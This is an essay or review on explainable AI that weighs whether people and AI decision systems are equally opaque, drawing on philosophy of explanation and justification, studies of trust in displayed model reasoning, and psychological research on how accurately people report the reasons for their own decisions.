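*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) disputes the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. Peters argues that giving a reason can make a person's decisions more transparent even if the reason began as a confabulation. Someone who gives a reason usually commits to thinking and acting accordingly, which some philosophers call "mindshaping". Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of work experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day,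 her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she starts to treat experience as a requirement. Her stated reason then accurately explains her later decisions, even if it didn't explain the first.

Peters draws on experiments that other writers cite against human self-knowledge. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to justify a choice they had not made. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons. In follow-up studies, participants who chose again between the same faces kept picking the one they had defended. Strandberg and colleagues misled people in a similar way about their own ratings of a political statement. Their attitudes changed, and the change persisted a week later, especially among those who had justified it.

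These experiments show that defending a view can make people keep it. They are weaker evidence that a stated reason guides new decisions, because participants returned to the same faces and issues. To support that further claim, Peters argues that people would constantly accuse one another of inconsistency if stated reasons did not guide behaviour, and that such accusations are not pervasive. But they might be uncommon because few people see enough of another person's decisions to make them. A refused applicant, for example, hears the reason for her own refusal but doesn't see the officer approve someone with an equally irregular income. Peters does expect the effect to be strongest where people check one another's decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

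Even when the commitment works, it helps later applicants more than it helps her, because the reason she received is still false in her case. It can also entrench a mistake, as it did for people who kept preferring a face they had never chosen.

A separate explanation tool has no comparable effect on the model it describes. In Peters's example, a model that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the tool lists age instead because the two are correlated in the records. The tool will keep wrongly listing age until a programmer corrects it. A person who gave age as the reason would then tend to start using age. Peters adds that forcing the model to follow the tool's simple explanation would defeat the purpose of having a complex model, if its complexity makes it more accurate.

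Peters also thinks human intuition can have a better origin than a network's outputs. An experienced doctor's snap judgment may come from rules she once learned and applied deliberately, even if she has since forgotten them, whereas a network finds its own correlations in data. He admits that professionals absorb prejudices the same way they absorb good rules, so this is a reason to trust some training, not intuition in general.

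### Can a language model be held to its reasons?

Peters was writing about a decision model with a separate tool attached. Many language models instead write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning stays in the context, the text the model uses to produce each new word, so the stated reasons can affect what comes next.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers some evidence that the content of a model's written reasoning affects its answer. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that it had written for a different question, then measured how probable its original answer was. On average, the probability fell in every model they tested. If the reasoning had only given the model more time to compute, the swap should have made little difference.

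This test is coarse, because a model could follow its written reasoning in general and still leave out a factor that swayed the answer. It also covers only one question at a time, whereas Peters's recruiter carries her reason from one candidate to the next. A language model that assesses each loan application in a fresh context has no record of the reasons it produced for earlier ones, so nothing commits it to applying them again.

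A bank could change that by putting earlier decisions and reasons in the model's context, or by training the model to decide as its stated reasons imply. It could then test whether this worked by submitting applications that differ only in the stated factor. Peters leaves room for this, since he says only that explanation systems *currently* lack this kind of control. The recruiter would still face her colleagues' criticism, while the model's consistency would depend on what the bank stores and how it trains the model. But this difference matters little to an applicant who only wants to predict the next decision.

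### Does displayed reasoning mislead people?

People trust a doctor's reasons partly because they expect the doctor to act on those reasons in future. Peters warns that they may extend the same trust to an AI system that gives similar reasons without any such commitment. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) give a related warning that the reasoning a language model displays makes it look like a thinker, and that people defer to it when they also believe it knows better than they do. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment.

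The most direct test is a preregistered experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), reported in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether each candidate should be hired, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that set the right answers. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this rating.

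Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned a small payment for each correct decision. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking before its recommendation appeared. The others saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra human information | Accuracy gained from extra information |
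|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

When participants knew something the AI didn't, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with it by about four points, and the length of the reasoning hardly mattered. Seeing the reasoning also reduced how much they gained from their extra knowledge. This may be partly because the reasoning had already made them more accurate, since Chen and colleagues say it modestly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information. But the reasoning could not have told participants anything about personality fit, so it gave them little reason to discount what they knew.

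This supports Peters's warning, but not necessarily his explanation of why people are misled, because nobody in the experiment received reasons from a human adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included human advisers in one of its four experiments. Participants answered science and logic questions, discussed them with an adviser, and then answered again. They relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. If people trusted AI only because its reasons resembled human ones, they should have trusted the humans at least as much. But the AI advisers were arguing for an answer in conversation, and may have argued better than the humans.

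Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, also found that people don't treat reasons they agree with as a guarantee of how an adviser will behave in future. When 121 participants chose an AI adviser for everyday dilemmas, they most often picked one whose reasons matched their values but whose recommendation did not. They rejected all the advisers on offer more often as the control they would hand over increased, from 12% of choices when they would consult the adviser to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

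It is less clear how much harm displayed reasoning does. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people answered ten law-school admission questions with an AI that got only five right. Adding a summary of the AI's reasoning raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, but participants' scores barely changed (6.18 without the summary and 6.11 with it). A group that saw full reasoning scored only 5.46, but that reasoning came from a different model, and the group had to press a button to see the model's answer, so the length of the reasoning may not be the cause.

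In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), showing participants the AI's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. Their acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, at 54.0% with the reasoning and 54.2% without it. The paper concludes that full reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but these figures don't support that for wrong answers. A one-sided argument for the AI's answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%, and arguments on both sides lowered it to 46.9%. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

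The tone of the displayed reasoning also affects how often people accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the end of the reasoning. Their 68 participants accepted the answer 96% of the time when the sentence expressed confidence, 84% when it expressed doubt, and 91% without it. People also don't necessarily prefer the reasoning that helps them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found that 50 participants preferred reasoning laid out as plans or subproblems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text.

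Peters suggests telling people that an explanation tool does not regulate the model, though he worries that this would also reduce trust in accurate systems. A brief warning may do little to change trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, an explanation of how language models work had no significant effect on trust. Feedback looks more promising. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each conversation, participants relied on a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time, compared with 48% without that feedback. But such feedback is not always available, since a bank, for example, rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

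### Maclure on courts and professions

In *AI, explainability and public reason*, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure (2021) attributes the difference to institutions. As Peters summarises the argument, judicial norms and social checks govern human decisions and can make up for individual failings, but they do not govern AI decisions in the same way. A judge may misunderstand her own motives, but she still has to give reasons in public, and the losing side can ask a higher court to examine them. Peters thinks Maclure concedes too much by treating an individual without institutional support as no more transparent than a machine. Their arguments complement each other, though, because appeals and professional reviews supply the criticism that Peters thinks leads people to act in line with the reasons they give.

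Institutions don't correct everything. Appeal courts, for example, mostly leave a trial judge's view of the witnesses alone. But much of what these institutions do could apply to AI. A law could let a refused applicant appeal to a person, make the bank keep records, and give a regulator access to the model. Some checks would work better on a model than on a person, since a reviewer could rerun the model. A regulator could also make the bank justify any refusal that conflicted with the model's earlier reasons, much as courts have to deal with precedent.

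Other parts transfer less easily. A doctor has a motive to be careful because she might lose her licence. A model can't be penalised in this way, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built or used it. An appeal also needs a second decision-maker that is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake, which rules out another copy of the same model. And if a model refuses thousands of people a day, its human reviewers may start approving its decisions without properly checking them.

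Many human decisions get no such review either. Few refused borrowers have anything like an appeal court, and often nobody checks the loan officer's reasons. Maclure's argument therefore justifies a higher standard for machines only when they replace people who work under these checks. If a consultant's colleagues review her diagnoses and the hospital then gives that work to a model that nobody reviews, it loses a safeguard. It could restore much of that safeguard by having the same colleagues review the model's diagnoses.

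## The case for judging results and justifications, not explanations

Both sides of the dispute over a double standard judge decision-makers by how well they can explain a decision, but some philosophers draw a different lesson from the weakness of human explanations. If doctors and judges do valuable work without being able to report how they reached their conclusions, perhaps explanation was never what made their work acceptable. On this view, a patient or a refused borrower should ask whether the system gets good results, or whether anyone can justify its decision.

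### Treatments nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 essay in the Hastings Center Report that evidence that a treatment works matters more than a theory of why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks hospitals should likewise choose between diagnostic systems by testing their accuracy. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems, but he calls this argument the best objection to his view.

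London also thinks explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but until then an explanation that any patient could follow had made a needlessly drastic operation look well founded.

His position is stricter than "accuracy is enough" suggests. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he wants trials that compare it with current care before hospitals adopt it. He applies this to the pneumonia system that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. In his view, the score was right for patients who receive the usual intensive care and would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needs that care. That seems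 correct, but somebody has to notice what a score predicts, and a doctor who can see that asthma lowered the score is much more likely to notice.

Critics also object to the comparison with drugs. A review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), reports the objection that a drug's measured effect usually carries over from the trial to ordinary practice, whereas a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city. London partly anticipates this by asking for tests on varied data and repeated audits after deployment. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) compares AI to radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because the operator must understand how they can fail. But a radiographer needs to know the machine's general weaknesses, not why each image came out as it did, so the analogy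 supports training and design explanations better than it supports a reason for every output.

### Robbins on checking the answer

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that decisions need explaining, rather than the people or systems that make them. He also thought that people who already know which considerations are acceptable don't need machine learning to make the decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, sympathise with his main claim but reject this second one. They point out that a law school might know that only college grades and admission test scores should count, and still need a model to find the combination of the two that picks out the most talented applicants.

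Robbins now thinks that whether an explanation is useful depends on whether anyone can check the answer. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025), he gives the example of a system that classifies a mole as cancerous. A doctor will order a biopsy to find out whether it is, so the patient gains nothing from learning that the system reacted to the mole's edge. An unexpected feature could suggest a hypothesis about skin cancer to researchers, but he counts that as scientific rather than ethical value.

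By contrast, nobody can verify a hiring system's choice of the best candidate, because even if the new employee does well, someone the company rejected might have done better. People judge a hiring committee by its criteria and its arguments for them, and Robbins thinks a post hoc tool can't supply these for a model. He compares the tool to an outside committee that sees the applications and the result, then guesses what the hiring committee was thinking without speaking to it. He would avoid opaque models altogether for decisions that require interpretability.

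The biopsy example covers only false positives. If the system classifies a cancerous mole as harmless, the doctor may never order the biopsy that would expose the error. An explanation might help, for instance by showing that the system gave no weight to a change the doctor considers alarming. The committee analogy also understates what explanation tools can do, because they can rerun the model, while an outsider can't rerun a hiring committee. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the more practical reply that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of the decisions they make with it.

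### What moved the decider and what justifies the decision

Babic and colleagues say more than Robbins about what should replace explanation. They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not they moved anyone.

Their example is John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it with no effort on his part. His motivating reason, that he wants to know whether he is infected, explains why he gave blood. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, so he had better reason to go to his doctor. Someone who knew John's motive exactly would still have to work out whether he acted well.

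A faithful explanation gives the reasons that motivated a decision, or whatever corresponds to them in a machine. A justification of the bank's refusal has to show that refusing the applicant was right, for example because she could not afford the repayments. Being plausible is not enough to make a justification sound. Even a sound one would not satisfy US credit rules, which require a faithful explanation.

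Babic and colleagues use two cases to argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the ethical use of AI. In one, an opaque model predicts when a patient will die. It resembles a deep network that Stanford researchers trained on health records to predict death within three to twelve months. They argue that the pressing question is whether the hospital should tell the patient at all, and that explaining the calculation would not make the news less disruptive. In the other, a model allocates scarce donor organs, and what matters is whether the distribution is morally acceptable.

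The mortality case shows that an explanation can be insufficient, but not that it is unnecessary. A patient who hears that she probably has six months to live may well want to know whether the prediction depends on something treatable. Another of their examples arguably counts against them. They imagine a fully transparent rule for allocating kidneys that is fair except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. They conclude that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, because people who understood this rule would trust it less. But those people would be right to trust it less, and they could discover the flaw only because the rule was transparent.

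### The appeal court and the kidney queue

Their best analogy is the appeal court. In much appellate review in US federal courts, the judges accept the trial court's findings of fact and look for legal errors. They assess the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, and don't ask whether something else influenced her, such as sympathy for the police from her time as a prosecutor. Evidence of a bribe would be an exception. So appeal courts mostly work without faithful explanations, even though the decisions they review are at least as serious as refusing a loan.

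However, an appeal court reviews the trial judge's own opinion. An opaque model produces no such opinion, so the hospital or bank that uses it has to write the justification itself. A reviewer would then be assessing the institution's case for its rule and its results, which is worth doing but differs somewhat from what an appeal court does.

Post hoc tools such as LIME don't fill this gap. Babic and colleagues say these tools are presented as giving motivating reasons but give something else, because a simple model fitted around one decision is not what produced the decision. They first describe the output as normative reasons "at most", but later argue that it isn't a good normative reason either, since an automated approximation does not reliably reflect moral considerations. The later claim is better supported. If LIME shows that a patient's age lowered his place in a queue, someone still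 has to argue that age ought to count.

They illustrate such an argument with Tom, who is low in a queue for a kidney. A justification would consider how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good life it would give him compared with other patients. It might also rule out some factors, such as race, whatever the consequences. Suppose the first 50 places in the queue go to older white patients in poor health, and the next 50 to young, healthy Black patients, including Tom in 57th place. The authors find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, unless perhaps the hospital had drawn lots, and they think a lottery would usually be the wrong way to allocate organs.

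They don't settle whether a justification should defend the process, the results or both, because they expect the answer to vary between fields. An institution such as a hospital could therefore defend whichever looks better, its process or its results. They accept that people can invent false justifications, but argue that having to state one at least gives critics something to challenge.

Sometimes a justification also depends on finding out why a system behaves as it does. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. The hospital could check this by following up the patients it refused, without looking inside any model, but it would still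 be investigating causes.

### Buijsman's reply on behalf of deciders

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, tries to rebut the argument from results by appealing to results. A hospital cares whether its final decisions are right, and a person usually makes those decisions after seeing the system's output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. People can also rely too much on a system. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters made worse decisions with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

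This shows that a system's accuracy is not enough, but it doesn't show that explanations would solve the problem. London had already called for trials that measure what happens to patients, which would reveal whether doctors were ignoring a good system or deferring to a bad one. Buijsman also concedes that the usual explanations, such as lists of influential factors, have brought little or no improvement. He points out that people who see them don't predict the system's behaviour any better either. He infers that these tools fail to provide understanding, and that the studies are therefore little guide to what real understanding would do. He may be right, but his argument then depends partly on explanations that nobody can yet supply.

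Buijsman's more encouraging evidence comes from a few studies in which people relied less on wrong answers when researchers tailored explanations to make the answers easier to check. Such an explanation need not be faithful to how the system reached its answer. If a system flags a tumour and points to the part of the scan that shows it, the radiologist can confirm the finding even if the system detected it some other way. In Babic and colleagues' terms, the system has given her a normative reason. This evidence is therefore clearer support for giving decision-makers something to check than for showing them how the model works.

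People who make decisions with AI may have a further claim to explanations because they take the blame. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (2026) points out that professional guidance holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with AI, and argues that this is hard to defend when they cannot realistically question its output.

Buijsman would allow opaque systems but recommends keeping their output out of the final decision. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty, and the doctor then bases her diagnosis on test results she understands. At a health insurer, a system pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who decide without AI assistance. In both cases, a person can explain the decision that matters without mentioning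 the model. This brings him close to Robbins's original claim that the decision needs explaining rather than the decider.

### The duty of consideration

The argument from results also faces moral objections that don't depend on how well the decisions turn out. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, answer London with the example of liver transplants. Many countries rank patients using a score based on three variables, and the United Kingdom uses one based on 28. Neural networks may match donors and recipients more accurately, but nobody can report how much each variable counted. A patient's home address or ethnicity might influence the ranking through a combination of clinical measurements. Someone who moves down the list may die as a result, and Rueda and colleagues think that person can reasonably ask what the decision was based on. They are less worried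 when there are enough livers for every compatible patient.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) gives a more general account of what would be wrong. It argues that people who make high-stakes decisions owe those affected a duty of consideration, which using an automated system sometimes violates. This includes evidential duties, which concern accuracy, evidence that the decider ignores, and evidence that it would be immoral to use. It also includes practical duties, which concern, among other things, the rules by which a decider turns evidence into a decision. The paper treats a violation as a weighty but not necessarily decisive consideration against opaque systems.

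Suppose the bank's officers misjudge 150 of every 1,000 applicants and its model misjudges 100. The woman the model refused would have repaid, so she is one of the 100. London's argument, carried over from medicine, supports using the model, since going back to the officers would mean 50 more mistakes, and they might have misjudged her too. Babic and colleagues could add that the bank can justify its rule and the pattern of lending it produces. Both are reasons for the bank to use the model, but she is asking about her own application.

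If her file contains someone else's missed payments, she only needs to see the file. Suppose instead that the file is correct, and the model marked her down for irregular income although her savings would cover a year of repayments. To argue back, she has to know that her income was the problem, and Buijsman is right that she can't learn this from accuracy figures. But she could get a remedy without an explanation of the model if an officer reviewed her application from scratch, as the insurer's employees do, and either approved it or gave a reason that she could dispute. However, officers who are less accurate than the model will also overturn some correct refusals.

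On Grant and colleagues' view, it matters why the model was wrong. If her savings were in the file and the model gave them no weight, the bank ignored evidence about her and so failed to consider her properly, even if she had gone on to default. If the model gave her savings proper weight but she resembled people who default, the bank may have considered her properly and still been mistaken, as a careful loan officer sometimes is.

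An opaque model makes it hard for the bank to know which of these happened. Rerunning her application with a higher savings figure could suggest whether the model uses savings at all, but not whether it gives them enough weight.

Whether better consideration is worth 50 more mistakes depends on how much harm the mistakes do. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, a study of two citizens' juries, members of the public who discussed kidney transplants thought the more accurate system was also the fairer one, although they still expected doctors to answer patients' questions. In criminal justice, they associated fairness with explainability. A lender may face a less stark choice, because it can let the model approve applicants and have officers consider everyone the model would refuse.

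## How accurately people explain their own decisions

When a model replaces a loan officer, how much a refused applicant loses depends partly on how accurately the officer would have explained the decision. Many writers on both sides of the double-standard dispute accept that people often misreport their reasons, and NIST relied on the same psychological research when it said that people's explanations of their own choices are largely unreliable. But the best-known experiments cover a fairly narrow range of decisions, and a large set of experiments from 2025 found that people were much more accurate.

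Nobody can directly observe what caused a person's decision, so psychologists have to check the person's explanation indirectly. They can vary one feature of a situation between groups and see whether the decisions change. They can also watch one person make many decisions and work out which factors predict them.

### Influences that people miss

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the most famous evidence. It reviewed earlier research and added several small experiments. In one, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had played a part.

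Since the stockings were identical, their quality can't explain this pattern. But the pattern doesn't show which people the position influenced, since some would have picked the right-most pair anyway. The problem is easier to see in an experiment on word association. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the relevant pairs doubled the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. On these figures, about half of the students who gave a target answer after memorising the relevant pairs would have given it anyway, so their explanations may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that an influence like this may be necessary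 without being sufficient, so a student might have needed both the word pairs and a mother who used Tide to give that answer.

People also name influences that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it added to the impact.

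In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found these traits irritating. They said the traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the traits seem irritating. Similarly, a loan officer might dislike an applicant and then notice her irregular income.

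Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their reactions by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by remembering how they came about. If so, people will be right whenever the real cause is also the obvious one. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a job applicant's file and varied five facts in it, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then judged the applicant and estimated how much each fact had influenced their judgments. When they judged her intelligence, their estimates matched the actual effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The correlations were much lower for how much they liked her (−0.31), how sympathetic they thought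 she would be (0.14) and how flexible (0.11).

Other people, who had only a brief description of each fact, guessed its effects about as accurately as the participants did. The correlation for their guesses about intelligence was 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's. This is a good test, but Nisbett and Bellows applied it only to averages. If the spilled coffee lowered one woman's opinion of the applicant and raised another's, and both women reported this correctly, the averages would not show it.

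The experiments also can't establish how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add, however, that they were no better at predicting the influences than the participants were at reporting them. They acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

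*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they have confused the decision process, which is what introspection should report, with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could correctly report that she compared the stockings and that the last pair felt smoothest, without knowing that its position made it feel that way. This may be an adequate defence of introspection, but it is less useful to a refused applicant. If the officer's dislike of her made her income look irregular, "your income looked irregular" is a true report of what the officer thought, but steadying her income might not help her.

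### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught individuals giving false reasons for their choices in the face-swapping experiment that Peters cites, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Each of the 120 participants chose between two women's faces 15 times, and on three of those trials the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the other one. Excluding two people who saw how the trick worked, there were 354 swaps. Participants noticed only 13% of them at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everything that came out in interviews afterwards. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

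Some of the reasons participants gave for swapped choices can't have been true of the original choice. For example, a participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose the woman in the swapped photo for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the photo he was holding was solemn. Raters who did not know which choices the experimenter had swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons given for swapped and unswapped choices.

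The similarity between the reasons people give for swapped and ordinary choices doesn't show that they make up both. Johansson and colleagues mention this radical reading, but a sincere witness who misremembers the colour of a car can sound exactly like one who remembers it correctly. On the swapped trials, the experimenter had also misled participants about what they chose. Someone who generally likes dark hair, and who apparently chose a dark-haired woman, has decent grounds for inferring that the hair was the reason. On the ordinary trials, participants had the right face in front of them, but the researchers couldn't check whether the reasons they gave were the real ones.

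The experiment shows that people can give a reason that played no part in their choice, and that listeners can't tell this from how they say it. It doesn't measure how often this happens when nobody has tricked them. A bank could cause the same problem by accident if it asked an officer to explain an old decision from a file that recorded the wrong outcome.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010), from the same research group, asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before they sampled their choice again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed the switch at least half the time.

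Researchers now disagree about whether people really fail to notice that their choices have been swapped. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two photographs on a screen, and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps when explaining their choices. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet, they identified 84% of those pairs and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others. The ten participants who had never mentioned a swap identified as many as everyone else did. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway. Participants' pupils, which tend to widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they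 did not mention.

This experiment differed from the 2005 one in three ways. Participants saw each swapped picture for five seconds before explaining it, no card trick persuaded them that the picture was the one they had chosen, and there were eight swaps instead of three, which were more likely to arouse suspicion. But suspicion from earlier swaps can't explain why participants detected the first one, which 24% mentioned at the time and 76% identified later. Grassi and colleagues also found that people detected swaps without reporting them in a second experiment, with 23 participants and photographs of faces.

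If many people notice the swaps and play along, the reasons they give are still unfaithful, but they are not confabulations, because these people know the reasons are false. The distinction would matter to a bank, because a loan officer who doesn't know why she refused an applicant needs help finding out, while one who knows but gives the official reason instead needs an incentive to be candid.

Reluctance to speak up probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback about their choices when told to look for it. Johansson and colleagues had expected most people given such instructions to spot the swaps immediately. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter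 seemed less reliable. This fits either explanation, since people who trust an experimenter may doubt their own memory or may be too polite to object.

### How well people know what they weighed

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's explanations of their decisions with many decisions they had made. Its five studies included 1,144 members of the US public, 723 of whom made 100 choices each, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The homes were hypothetical, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After the last choice, they rated how much each attribute had influenced their choices.

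The researchers compared these ratings with weights that they worked out from the choices. In the fullest version of their model, the value of a home is the sum of its scores on the nine attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Here a₁ is the home's score on the first attribute and w₁ is the weight the person gives it, from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing home A over home B depends on the difference in value:

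P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the home with the higher value. A computer searches for weights that fit the person's 100 choices. If someone keeps choosing the larger home despite a worse kitchen, the fitted weight for size is high. Morris and colleagues tested the method on simulated deciders whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

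Many people don't weigh everything like this, so the researchers also fitted simpler methods. Some people choose on a single attribute, while others give equal weight to every attribute they care about. Some consider only which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Combining these shortcuts gives six possible methods, including full weighing.

To see how the scoring works, suppose a loan officer considers steady income, savings and time at the current address. The weights fitted to her decisions are 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and the weights she reports are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The fitted weights average 0.4, so they differ from their average by 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. Her reported weights average about 0.43, and differ from it by about 0.27, 0.07 and −0.33. Multiplying the differences in pairs and adding them up gives 0.26. The squared differences add up to 0.42 for the fitted weights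 and about 0.187 for the reported ones. The correlation is then:

r = 0.26 / √(0.42 × 0.187) ≈ 0.93

She has the order right, and 0.93 is a very good score. But she overstates the importance of savings, and she thinks time at the address counted a little when it didn't count at all. If she gave an applicant time at the address as a reason for refusal, the reason would be false.

The table gives the average results for real participants. Morris and colleagues ran the study of homes twice, once with the same choices for everyone and once with a new set for each person.

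| | Homes, same choices | Homes, new choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' correlation (approximate) | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| Identified their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the studies of homes and 15% in the study of films relied on a single attribute. They could get a nearly perfect score just by naming it, so the third row of the table is a fairer measure of how well people report a more complicated decision. The results also don't depend on people knowing which attributes they ignored. When the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

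People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Random guessing among the six methods would be right 17% of the time. Participants did two or three times better than that, but most still got it wrong. Accuracy varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance.

The remaining 421 people were observers, who each watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then reported that person's weights and method. Observers earned more if they were accurate, while the original participants had no such incentive. The observers were reasonably accurate on homes, but in both studies the people who had made the choices were more accurate. They therefore passed the test of introspection that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed.

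Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could have another source. A decider might remember earlier choices between real homes, or know that she is the kind of person who hates small flats. But participants with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the decider in age, race and other respects did no better than those who didn't. These findings are evidence against the alternatives but don't rule them out.

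The researchers also described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. Three predicted 0.80 and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. As a group, the scientists predicted almost exactly how many people would identify their own method. If specialists underestimated people's accuracy about the weights this much, philosophers and regulators who rely on the same older literature may well have done so too.

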